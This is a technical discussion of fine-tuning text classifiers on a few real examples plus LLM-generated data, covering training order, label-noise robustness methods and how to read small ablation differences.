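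Forgetting the details of 32 particular reviews does no harm if the classifier keeps the general patterns it learned from them. Losing those patterns lowers its accuracy on new real texts.

### Ways to combine real and generated examples

Training on the real examples first helps the filter recognise wrong labels, but training then ends on the less reliable data.

The opposite order is common in computer vision. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) describes training on generated data until accuracy on a real evaluation set stops improving, then retraining on real data. This order ends training on correct labels and realistic inputs, but the filter has to work without knowledge from real examples, and a last stage on 32 texts can easily overfit them.

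Mixing real and generated examples in one stage is simplest, but with 32 real examples, 10,000 generated ones and a batch size of 16, only about one batch in 20 would contain a real example. Repeating the real examples solves this, and so does fixing their share of each batch. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection, each training example came from the real pool with a probability of one half, regardless of the number of generated images.

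Real examples can also be mixed into a second stage of mostly generated data, which researchers call replay. Replay corrects itself to some extent, because the slope of the loss is the prediction minus the target, so a real example has more effect as the classifier forgets it. However, a large classifier can memorise 32 examples and still follow the generator's mistakes everywhere else, so perfect accuracy on the replayed examples doesn't show that it has kept the general rule.

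A penalty on changing the weights needs no real examples in the second stage. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the real examples, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{generated}} + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $F_i$ the importance of the weight. The simplest version sets every $F_i$ to 1. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known alternative, estimates importance from how strongly each weight affects the predictions for the earlier examples. That estimate would be rough with only 32 examples. Either version also resists useful changes, and a strong penalty would leave the classifier close to where the real examples left it. SuperGen and FewGen didn't use one, though Delora's penalty on its "clean" adapter works in a similar way.

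### Real first or all together

FewGen includes one comparison of these options. Meng and colleagues trained the classifier in a single stage on the real and generated examples together. They repeated the real examples 100 times to make the two sets comparable in size, and they report a much worse result without the repetition. In the table of scores, MNLI scores are for the first test set, and the averages use both. For CoLA, "real examples only" is standard fine-tuning, as in FewGen.

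| Task | Real examples only | Union | Real first, generated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.3 | 68.9 | 75.7 |
| QQP | 65.5 | 64.3 | 71.5 |
| QNLI | 64.5 | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| CoLA | 33.9 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| RTE | 69.1 | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| MRPC | 74.5 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Average | 67.1 | 67.3 | 72.8 |

Training in two stages did better on every task, by 5.5 points on average. Training on the union scored almost the same as training on the real examples alone, so the thousands of generated texts added little overall. They helped on QNLI and MRPC but lowered the RTE score by 9.5 points, to 59.6, where guessing gets about 50. That drop is much larger than the variation between draws of the real examples.

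It is unclear how much of this is due to the order. Meng and colleagues write only that they fine-tuned "directly" on the union, without stating whether they kept label smoothing, temporal ensembling and the filter. If they kept all three, the whole 5.5-point difference comes from how the data were combined, but if they dropped them, much of it comes from losing their protection against wrong labels. Removing temporal ensembling from the two-stage procedure lowers the score by 3.2 points and removing label smoothing lowers it by 0.5, so if the effects are additive, the order would account for less than 2 points. Two further runs would settle this, one training on the union with all three protections and the other training in two stages without them.

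On RTE, the order probably matters with or without temporal ensembling. Two-stage training without it still scored 66.6, 7 points more than training on the union. Memorisation could explain the difference. In the union, the classifier trains on each real pair 100 times per pass, so it soon fits those pairs and their gradients shrink towards zero. After that, it learns almost entirely from the generated pairs. In two-stage training, the first stage uses only the real pairs.

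### Does temporal ensembling prevent forgetting?

Meng and colleagues also expected FewGen's temporal ensembling to prevent forgetting, because the averages include predictions the classifier made soon after learning from the real examples. This is plausible, but the averages record that learning only indirectly.

The averaged predictions cover only the generated texts. The classifier could keep its predictions for these and still change its predictions for real texts, which differ in style. FewGen also doesn't update the averages until step 200, when the classifier has trained on 3,200 generated texts, so they never include its predictions from just after the first stage. Until then, only the lower learning rate and label smoothing limit how much the classifier's predictions change.

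The earliest predictions also lose their direct weight. After $t$ updates, the first one has a weight of

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}}{1-\gamma^t}$$

With FewGen's momentum of 0.9, the first prediction makes up 5.9 per cent of the averaged prediction after 10 updates and 0.5 per cent after 30, when training ends. The first five predictions, which cover the first 1,000 steps, together make up about 3 per cent of the final average.

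These percentages understate how much can survive. With the penalty at full weight, each new prediction stays close to the previous average and so carries much of it forward. Under the assumptions of the earlier drift calculation, each update moves the average only 1/210 of the way towards the smoothed label, so 87 per cent of the original distance remains after 29 more updates. The penalty could therefore preserve most of what the classifier predicted at step 200, even though that first prediction has almost no direct weight left.

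The filter limits this effect because the penalty doesn't apply to the texts it drops. If the real examples taught the classifier that a certain kind of pair is neutral, and the generator labelled such pairs "entailment", the filter drops most of them. So when the real examples and the generator conflict, whether the classifier keeps what it learned from the real examples depends more on the filter than on the penalty.

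The ablation can't confirm that temporal ensembling keeps the classifier from forgetting what it learned from the real examples. The RTE result fits that claim best, because two-stage training without temporal ensembling scored 66.6, below the 69.1 from real examples alone, though this difference is within the spread between draws. But removing temporal ensembling also lowered SuperGen's average score by 4.1 points, and SuperGen's classifier wasn't trained on any real examples. Temporal ensembling clearly helps for other reasons, so a lower score without it is weak evidence of forgetting.

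An easy, direct test would measure accuracy on held-out real texts just before the second stage and at every update during it, with and without the penalty. If accuracy fell early in the second stage, and fell less with the penalty, that would support Meng and colleagues' claim. They don't report these measurements or the accuracy on the 32 or 48 training examples after the second stage.

An older method, learning without forgetting, uses a similar penalty with a fixed target. The existing model makes predictions for all the new examples before it trains on them, and the penalty keeps its later predictions close to these. In FewGen, this would mean classifying the generated texts once at step 0 and storing the predictions as targets. The targets would reflect what the classifier had learned by the end of training on the real examples.

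But a fixed target also preserves mistakes. On QNLI, a classifier trained on the real examples alone gets only 64.5 per cent right, and keeping it close to those predictions would prevent much of the 12-point gain that followed. One compromise is to start the moving average from the stored predictions, which keeps a record of step 0 but still lets later training correct the mistakes. This requires one extra pass over the generated texts and seems worth trying.

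### When more real examples make generated data harmful

Meng and colleagues also tested SuperGen's generated data with different numbers of real MNLI examples. They first trained the classifier in the ordinary way on half of the real examples, keeping the other half for development, and then continued on the generated data with the full procedure. The second stage clearly improved accuracy with 32 to 64 real examples per label, no longer helped with 128, and made the classifier worse with 256. With 256 per label, the first stage had used only 384 real pairs.

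Their explanation is that the generator never saw any real examples, so its texts may not have been good enough to improve a classifier that had seen a fair number of them. They suggest showing real examples to the generator or tuning it on them. FewGen later tuned its generator on real examples, but only 16 per label, so it doesn't show whether better texts would have prevented the harm at 256.

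Forgetting is another possible explanation, and SuperGen's settings make it more likely. The temporal-ensembling penalty gains weight slowly, which suits a classifier that starts with no knowledge of the task. A classifier trained on 384 real pairs already makes much better predictions, but the penalty is weakest when the generated data starts to change them. The paper doesn't mention adjusting the schedule for this test.

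The filter could explain the lack of gain at 128 examples. If a good classifier drops every pair whose label differs from its own prediction, it learns little from the pairs that remain. That wouldn't explain why accuracy fell at 256. Training on the same generated texts but finishing on the real examples would help to separate the explanations. If this restored the lost accuracy, the texts would be usable and the original training order would have caused the drop.

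A small calculation shows how the same generated data can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose the task is to estimate one number. An estimate from $n$ real examples has an expected squared error of $v/n$. The generated data gives an estimate that is off by $b$, however many texts there are. If the final estimate gives the generated data a weight $u$, and the real examples $1-u$, its expected squared error is

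$$E = (1-u)^2\,\frac{v}{n} + u^2b^2$$

The table shows this error in units of $b^2$ for a case in which the two sources are equally good at 32 real examples.

| Real examples | Real only | Generated data always has half the weight | Generated data has the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

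With a fixed weight, the generated data helps the classifier at 32 and 64 real examples but harms it at 128 and 256. The best weight falls from 50 to 11 per cent as the number of real examples grows, and using it prevents the harm, though the benefit shrinks to almost nothing. The point at which a fixed weight starts to harm depends on the numbers chosen here. Still, SuperGen's approach resembles the fixed weight, because it apparently kept its second stage the same for every number of real examples.

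More general theoretical results also imply a best proportion of generated data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a test error that first falls and then rises as the share of generated data grows. The best share depends on the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, a measure of how much one distribution has to change to become the other. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) works out the best mixing weight for regression models trained repeatedly on a mix of real data and the previous model's output. Neither result gives a number for fine-tuning a text classifier, because the relevant distance is unknown in that setting, so practitioners have to find the proportion by testing on real examples.

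### Newer experiments on proportion

In the most detailed recent experiment on text, *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) studied patents for assistive technology. It used open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to write technical texts for 64 labels, several of which can apply to one patent. The hardest setting had 165 real patents, with only two or three examples for most labels.

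Adding generated texts to 165 real patents raised the micro F1 (which pools the decisions for all labels) of BERT-for-Patents, a BERT model pretrained on patents, from 0.120 to 0.702. Repeating the real patents alone until the training set was as large as the mixed one gave 0.678. The classifier that scored 0.120 had probably not trained long enough, since ten passes over 165 patents in batches of 16 amount to only about 110 training steps. Comparisons between a small real set and a large mixed one should therefore use a similar number of steps.

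Yousefiramandi and Cooney then kept the total size fixed and varied the share of real patents.

| Training data | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Only real patents, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| 20 to 30% real | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Only generated texts | 0.290 | 0.183 |

Both classifiers scored best when trained on a mix with 20 to 30 per cent real patents. The benefit was tiny for BERT-for-Patents and large for ModernBERT, a newer general-purpose model. ModernBERT's scores depend partly on numerical precision, but in a more precise rerun it scored about 0.274 when trained on generated texts alone, still well below its score with the mix.

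In FewGen's union, 3,200 of the 13,200 texts (24 per cent) were copies of real examples, which is within this range. The proportion was therefore probably not the problem, although the best share could easily differ between patents and sentence pairs.

The gain from generated texts shrank as the number of real patents grew. With 1,409 real patents, the score rose from 0.637 to 0.793, and with 9,566 it rose from 0.876 to 0.883. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report the best of many combinations of generator and method, so the second gain could be partly luck. Still, the generated data did not visibly lower the overall score, even with far more real data than in SuperGen's test. Yousefiramandi and Cooney's prompts included real patents with the intended labels, so their result fits Meng and colleagues' explanation that SuperGen's texts were worse because the generator had seen no real examples.

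Realism also seems to matter more when there is more real data. With 165 patents, the less realistic sets of generated texts gave larger gains, but they also contained 50 to 70 times as many texts as the more realistic sets, which were paraphrases of real patents. With 1,409 patents, the sets that most resembled real patents tended to help most.

In other studies, too, the benefit was largest when real examples were scarce. In Schindler and Ruz's experiments, filtered generated texts beat interpolated examples by 4.9 points with 10 real examples per class, but by much less with 50. In *Synthline* (2025), a classifier for defects in written software requirements performed poorly when trained on real data alone. Adding texts from GPT-4o raised its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, from 0.310 to 0.575.

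*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compared texts generated by a language model with simpler ways of creating extra examples for emotion classification. The language model had a small advantage with up to 1,000 training examples. From 2,000 on, two of the simpler methods, one of them similar to SMOTE, did better, and their lead reached 7.6 points of macro F1 at 5,000. These results favor trying the simpler methods first when thousands of real examples are available.

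### Newer experiments on order

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also compared four orders: real first, generated first, alternating blocks of batches from each, and everything shuffled together. In 144 runs, shuffling did better than the other three, which seems to contradict FewGen. But in the staged runs the real data got only five passes, or about 55 steps for 165 patents unless they repeated the patents. The classifier can't have learned much about 64 labels in so short a first stage, whereas FewGen's lasted 1,000 steps. The result is a good reason to try shuffling, but weak evidence against a longer first stage on real examples.

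Starting with real data can also work with far larger sets. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 classifier on up to 391,722 real MNLI pairs, then on 18,020 to 73,080 unfiltered generated pairs. Classifiers that had seen few real pairs improved, and with enough generated pairs they improved about as much as with additional real ones. Classifiers that were already well trained gained little from either kind of pair.

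Unlike in SuperGen's test, the generated pairs didn't clearly harm a well-trained classifier on MNLI itself. The generator was another Llama-2 model, fine-tuned on the full MNLI training set, so its texts were probably much closer to the real task than CTRL's. This again suggests that poor texts were part of SuperGen's problem. The experiment is unrealistic for someone with 32 examples, though, because they wouldn't have such a generator.

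Zhang and Pavlick also tested the classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming entailment whenever both sentences use the same words. In most settings, further training on real pairs helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than further training on generated ones. For the classifier that had started with 20,000 real pairs, the generated data raised the MNLI score but lowered the HANS score, so a classifier can get worse on difficult cases while its ordinary test score improves. Zhang and Pavlick didn't test mixing real and generated pairs.

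Studies of images disagree on whether to train on generated images first and real ones second, or to mix the two. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025), training in sequence beat mixing in 10 of 12 comparisons, often by the widest margin when real images were scarcest. With one way of generating images, the sequence scored 55.6 and mixing 34.8 when only 2.5 per cent of the real training images were available. With 10 per cent, the scores were 56.3 and 51.1. But in *The Change You Want To Detect* (2025), which covers detecting changes in satellite images, mixing beat the same sequence on a large collection. The researchers suggest that the long final stage made the model forget what it had learned from the generated images and overfit the real ones.

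Replay has worked well where the earlier data is plentiful. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) describes a language model that lost most of its ability to judge entailment when it trained only on mathematics. When it trained on one entailment example for every three mathematics examples, it scored 85.6 per cent on entailment and did as well on mathematics as it had when trained on mathematics alone. Even a small share of entailment examples raised its entailment score by 67 points over training on mathematics alone. However, these examples were varied enough to represent the whole task, which 32 examples are not.

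*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that adding some of the later training data to pretraining helped a model with 135 million parameters retain more of what it learned from that data after further fine-tuning on something else. For generated data, this suggests adding a few generated texts to the first stage and reusing the real examples in the second, so that neither stage begins with an abrupt change.

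### Choosing an order

With about 16 real examples per label, FewGen's order is the best-supported choice for text, if the second stage uses a low learning rate, temporal ensembling and a filter. It would also be easy to reserve about a quarter of each second-stage batch for real examples. The union failed on RTE, but that doesn't rule this out, because here the classifier would already have learned from the real examples before it saw the generated ones. None of these experiments tested the combination, so it needs to be compared with FewGen's order alone.

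With 100 or more real examples per label, it makes sense to train for less time on the generated data or to finish training on the real examples. It also makes sense to save a copy of the classifier before training on the generated data, to use if the later version does worse on held-out real texts.

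## Checking whether the measures helped

Neither SuperGen nor FewGen includes a run that continues training on the generated data with plain cross-entropy and none of the measures. Meng and colleagues removed one component at a time, so their results don't show how much the whole procedure adds to ordinary training. Anyone who applies the procedure to a new task can run this comparison, because the classifier is small and each run takes only a few thousand steps.

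### Which runs to make

| Run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Real examples only | Does the generated data help at all? |
| Generated data with plain cross-entropy | How well does ordinary training cope with the wrong labels? |
| Full procedure | Do the measures together improve on ordinary training? |
| Full procedure without one component (one run each for selection, smoothing, the temporal-ensembling penalty and the filter) | Does this component still add anything when the others are present? |
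| Plain cross-entropy with the filter alone ($\lambda = 0$, $\delta = 0.8$) | Is dropping doubtful texts enough? |
| Plain cross-entropy with the penalty alone ($\delta = 0$) | Does holding predictions to their average help when every text stays? |

All runs with generated data should start from the same classifier, fine-tuned on the real examples, and train for the same number of steps. The run without selection should use as many texts as the run with selection, chosen at random, for the same reason that filters need a random-removal control.

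Removing components one at a time can give a very different impression from adding them one at a time. Suppose plain training scores 66, the filter alone 70, the penalty alone 70 and both together 71. Removing either one from the full procedure lowers the score by only one point, so each looks nearly useless, although adding either one to plain training raises the score by four points and adding both raises it by five.

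The baseline should train on every real example available, including those that the other runs set aside for development. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) uses this kind of baseline for labels from weak sources such as hand-written rules, comparing a model trained on the noisy labels with one trained only on the small hand-labelled validation set. A third model, which is worth adding to the plan, trains on the noisy labels first and then on the validation set.

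### Reading small differences

Training the same classifier twice can give very different scores. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2 scored 85.7 on a question-answering task after training on correct answers. It scored 52.2 when the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the answers with random ones, and 73.9 when they replaced 40 per cent. Adding wrong answers is very unlikely to have raised the score by 22 points, so chance probably affected at least one of these runs.

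Repeating each run gives a standard deviation $s$, and with $n$ repeats the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

if the runs are independent. On MNLI, FewGen's standard deviation over five draws of the real examples was 1.6 with the full procedure and 1.3 without label smoothing. That makes the standard error 0.9, larger than the difference of 0.7. The table applies the formula to several of FewGen's results.

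| Component removed | Task | Fall in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | MNLI | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Label smoothing | Average of seven tasks | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Temporal ensembling | MNLI | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Temporal ensembling | QQP | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Temporal ensembling | CoLA | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Temporal ensembling | Average of seven tasks | 3.2 | 0.8 |

With only five repeats, a difference must be at least about 2.4 standard errors for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Temporal ensembling's effect exceeds this threshold on MNLI, QQP and the average. Its effect on CoLA is the largest but also one of the least certain. For label smoothing on MNLI, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.8, so FewGen's results are too imprecise to determine whether smoothing helps.

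Testing on many tasks also produces false alarms. Two components and seven tasks make 14 comparisons. If neither component had any effect, there would still be about an even chance that at least one difference passed the usual 5 per cent test. The average over tasks is therefore safer to rely on than the best single result.

If both versions use the same five draws of real examples, subtracting their scores draw by draw makes the comparison more precise, because it removes the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, the standard error for smoothing on MNLI would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. Detecting a true difference of 0.7 points four times out of five would then take about 15 draws instead of 68. The FewGen paper gives only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't do this subtraction.

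### Why 32 examples cannot tune the settings

With two labels, FewGen's development set has 32 examples. If the classifier gets 80 per cent right, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{32}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points. A single example is worth 3.1 points, about as much as temporal ensembling added on average.

Comparing two settings on the same 32 examples is somewhat more precise, because only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If these are 10 per cent of the examples, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points. A setting that is truly 2 points better would then score higher on the development set only about 64 per cent of the time.

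Trying more settings makes the problem worse. Three values each for $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ give 27 combinations. Under the same assumption about disagreements, the top-scoring combination would appear about 8 points more accurate than it is, even if all 27 were equally good. Someone would then report a large gain from tuning that disappears on new texts.

Meng and colleagues made more modest use of their development set, choosing between two learning rates and two batch sizes for the first stage. They list one fixed set of values for the second stage. Fixed defaults are the sensible choice for $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ when there are so few examples. Another option is to tune them on a similar public task with plenty of human labels, then reuse the values unchanged.

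Checking whether the whole procedure helped requires a larger test sample. With 500 real texts and the same 10 per cent disagreement, the standard error of a difference falls to 1.4 percentage points, and with 2,000 it falls to 0.7. Using these texts to choose settings would bring back the same inflation in a milder form.

Real examples with clean labels may also be more useful for training than for development. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with RoBERTa on eight collections of real texts labelled by rules or other cheap sources. COSINE, one of the best noise-robust methods tested, used the clean examples only to choose its settings. The alternative ignored the noisy labels and trained on the clean examples. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean examples per class. With ten per class, training on the clean examples with low-rank adapters already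 did better on three of the four text classification tasks.

When all the methods were then trained further on the clean examples, the sophisticated ones barely beat ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy labels followed by fine-tuning on the clean ones, even with only five clean examples per class. The noisy labels came from rules, and a generator's labels differ from those, but the result is still a good reason to include that simple baseline.

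### Choosing settings on generated data

Held-out generated texts are plentiful, so it is tempting to tune on them instead. This can work if their label errors are random. With two classes and a share $e$ of wrong labels, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy

$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 80 and 90 per cent score 68 and 74 per cent. The gap shrinks, but the better classifier still scores higher.

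Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of classifiers on held-out generated data. Suppose 10 per cent of the generated pairs start from a bare list and all carry the wrong label "entailment". A classifier that copies this mistake and gets everything else right scores 100 per cent on that data, while one that gets every pair right scores 90. Tuning on these scores would select the worse classifier, and it would favour any setting that makes the classifier imitate the generator more closely.

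In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu and colleagues found that settings chosen on noisily labelled validation data did no better than settings picked at random. Using the noisy data only to decide when to stop training is less risky. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared stopping points chosen on noisy and on clean validation sets. On news texts with 40 per cent random errors, using the noisy set lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The loss reached 2 points at the highest noise rates and was 1 to 2 points when the errors came from labelling rules.

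### Signs of trouble during training

Four records, which cost little to keep, can show what went wrong before anyone has a large test sample:

- the share of texts that the filter keeps for each label, at every update
- accuracy on the same held-out real examples after each stage
- the classifier's confidence in labels known to be wrong
- the accuracy of early checkpoints (saved copies of the classifier) and of the final one

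The share of texts kept is easiest to judge against the hand-checked error rate. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong and the filter drops 60 per cent of the texts, at least three quarters of the dropped texts had correct labels. If the share kept differs greatly between labels, the filter may be increasing class imbalance.

With only 32 held-out real examples, a fall in accuracy is clearly visible only if it is 10 points or more.

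The hand-checked sample already provides known wrong labels. In the earlier example, someone checked 200 texts and found 30 mislabelled. Leaving those 30 labels uncorrected in a diagnostic run shows how the classifier treats a generator's actual mistakes. If its confidence in the wrong labels starts low and climbs, it is memorising them. If its confidence is high from the first update, that suggests it has learned the mistake as a general rule, and a better prompt or relabelling will then help more than any change to the loss. The same 200 texts also show what share of the right labels and what share of the wrong labels the filter keeps, although with only 30 wrong labels, the share for those has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

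A large gap between the best early checkpoint and the final one is another sign of memorisation. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. It reached 85.9 per cent accuracy when they stopped early and 65.1 per cent when they trained it to the end. But the labels can be bad even when there is no gap. On Hausa news headlines, where rules had got half of the labels wrong, the early and final checkpoints both scored 47.0. Correct labels would have given 83.6, so the classifier had evidently learned the rules' mistakes by the early checkpoint.

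### Independent tests of noise-robust training

Several groups have compared noise-robust methods on pretrained text classifiers, using real texts with wrong labels. These comparisons test the more general claim that such classifiers need special protection against label noise. None of the comparisons here includes SuperGen's combination of temporal ensembling and a filter.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* gives the clearest case for early stopping. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues checked accuracy on a noisy validation set during training and kept the best checkpoint, both for plain BERT and for four noise-handling methods. These included co-teaching, in which two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on, and a noise matrix, which is a form of forward correction. The table gives the percentage accuracy for three of the methods.

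| Training | AG News, 40% random errors | AG News, 70% random errors | IMDb, 40% flipped | Yorùbá headlines, 33% errors from rules | Hausa headlines, 50% errors from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Plain, trained to the end | 84.5 | 43.8 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 47.0 |
| Plain, early stopping | 92.4 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| Label smoothing | 92.5 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
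| Co-teaching | 92.2 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 61.4 | 31.7 |
| Noise matrix | 92.3 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 66.0 | 46.6 |

Early stopping recovered most of the accuracy lost to random errors, and the other methods added little. Co-teaching gained 3.5 points on IMDb, about 2.7 standard errors, but lost 15 points on the Hausa headlines. The comparison even favoured the noise-handling methods, since co-teaching used the true error rate and the noise matrix used the true error table. Label smoothing was the least risky of these methods, never falling more than about half a point below early stopping in these columns.

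The researchers also tested whether the training loss separates wrong labels from right ones. It separated them well for random errors but much less well for errors from rules. None of the methods improved the separation, which probably explains why they rarely improved accuracy.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, repeated this kind of test with labels that language models had assigned. They ran plain BERT and the other methods with five seeds each, and always used the checkpoint that did best on a noisy validation set. The table compares five sources of error on SemEval, where the task is to identify which of nine classes of relation holds between two words in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong in the first four columns and 16 per cent in the last.

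| Method | Random | Shifted to one other class | Instance-dependent | Labels from Llama-3-70B | Labels from expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 65.1 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 51.6 | 84.1 |
| Co-teaching | 70.3 | 43.9 | 67.1 | 52.5 | 79.0 |
| JoCoR | 73.5 | 44.9 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 79.2 |
| NPC | 57.7 | 42.6 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 81.2 |
| DyGen | 73.1 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 82.3 |
| SiDyP | 74.3 | 59.6 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 85.9 |

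JoCoR, which trains two networks to make similar predictions, gained 8 points with random errors and 11 with artificial instance-dependent noise. It gained less than 2 points with Llama's labels and lost 5 with labels from rules. Success on artificial noise is therefore a poor guide to success on a language model's errors, even when that noise is instance-dependent.

SiDyP, the paper's own method, did best in every column. It looks up the labels of similar texts to find candidates for the true label, then trains a second model to turn noisy labels into corrected ones. Its advantage depended on the task. On 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 topics, plain BERT scored 71.2, four older methods 70.6 to 71.4 and SiDyP 72.7. Llama-3-70B, which supplied the labels, classified 74.0 per cent of the test texts correctly, more than any of these methods, so any such comparison should include the labelling model.

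Yuan and colleagues' Delora experiments used a much larger classifier, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. With 40 per cent of the SST-2 labels flipped at random, plain training scored 64.6, co-teaching 67.2 and Delora 95.8. The plain score is close to the 65.1 that BERT reached on IMDb when it trained to the end. Early stopping alone raised that BERT score by 21 points. If the plain Llama classifier had also memorised the flipped labels, stopping it sooner would have narrowed Delora's lead considerably.

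Delora's gains on naturally occurring errors are harder to explain this way. It scored 60.1 on the Hausa headlines and 78.6 on the Yorùbá ones, against 49.8 and 67.0 for plain training. Co-teaching did worse than plain training on both. But Delora also has GPT-4o relabel the doubtful texts, so some of its advantage comes from new information about the labels rather than from better training on the old ones.

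Training fewer weights is a simpler protection, but it doesn't always work. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study in which small adapters generally resisted label noise better than full fine-tuning, because they have less capacity to memorise. But in the paper's own test with flipped labels, Qwen2 lost the most accuracy even though the researchers trained it with adapters.

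Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, report what looks like the strongest case for removing noise. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, with early stopping, to tell difficult sentences from easy ones. They labelled every Wikipedia sentence difficult and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, easy, so many labels were wrong. The score was the chance that the model ranks a difficult sentence above an easy one, where 0.5 is guessing. With 363,000 English sentences, plain training scored 0.52. After they removed unusual sentences, which they found by clustering BERT's embeddings, the score was 0.92.

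Wrong labels probably do not explain most of that gain. The clustering removed only 0.8 per cent of the sentences, and a plain classifier trained on French scored 0.85 on the English test. Plain training on English probably failed for another reason, perhaps because difficult sentences outnumbered easy ones by 15 to 1. With 2.3 million French sentences, plain training scored 0.920. The best method, label smoothing combined with a confidence filter, scored 0.940, while co-teaching scored only 0.54.

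Khallaf and Sharoff also read some of the sentences that three detection methods had all flagged as noisy. They found nothing wrong with 40 per cent of the 230 English sentences and 33 per cent of the 237 French ones. Only 20 per cent of the English sentences and 26 per cent of the French ones had a wrong label, and most of the other problems were fragments, lists and leftover markup. Agreement between several detectors therefore doesn't replace reading a sample of what they remove.
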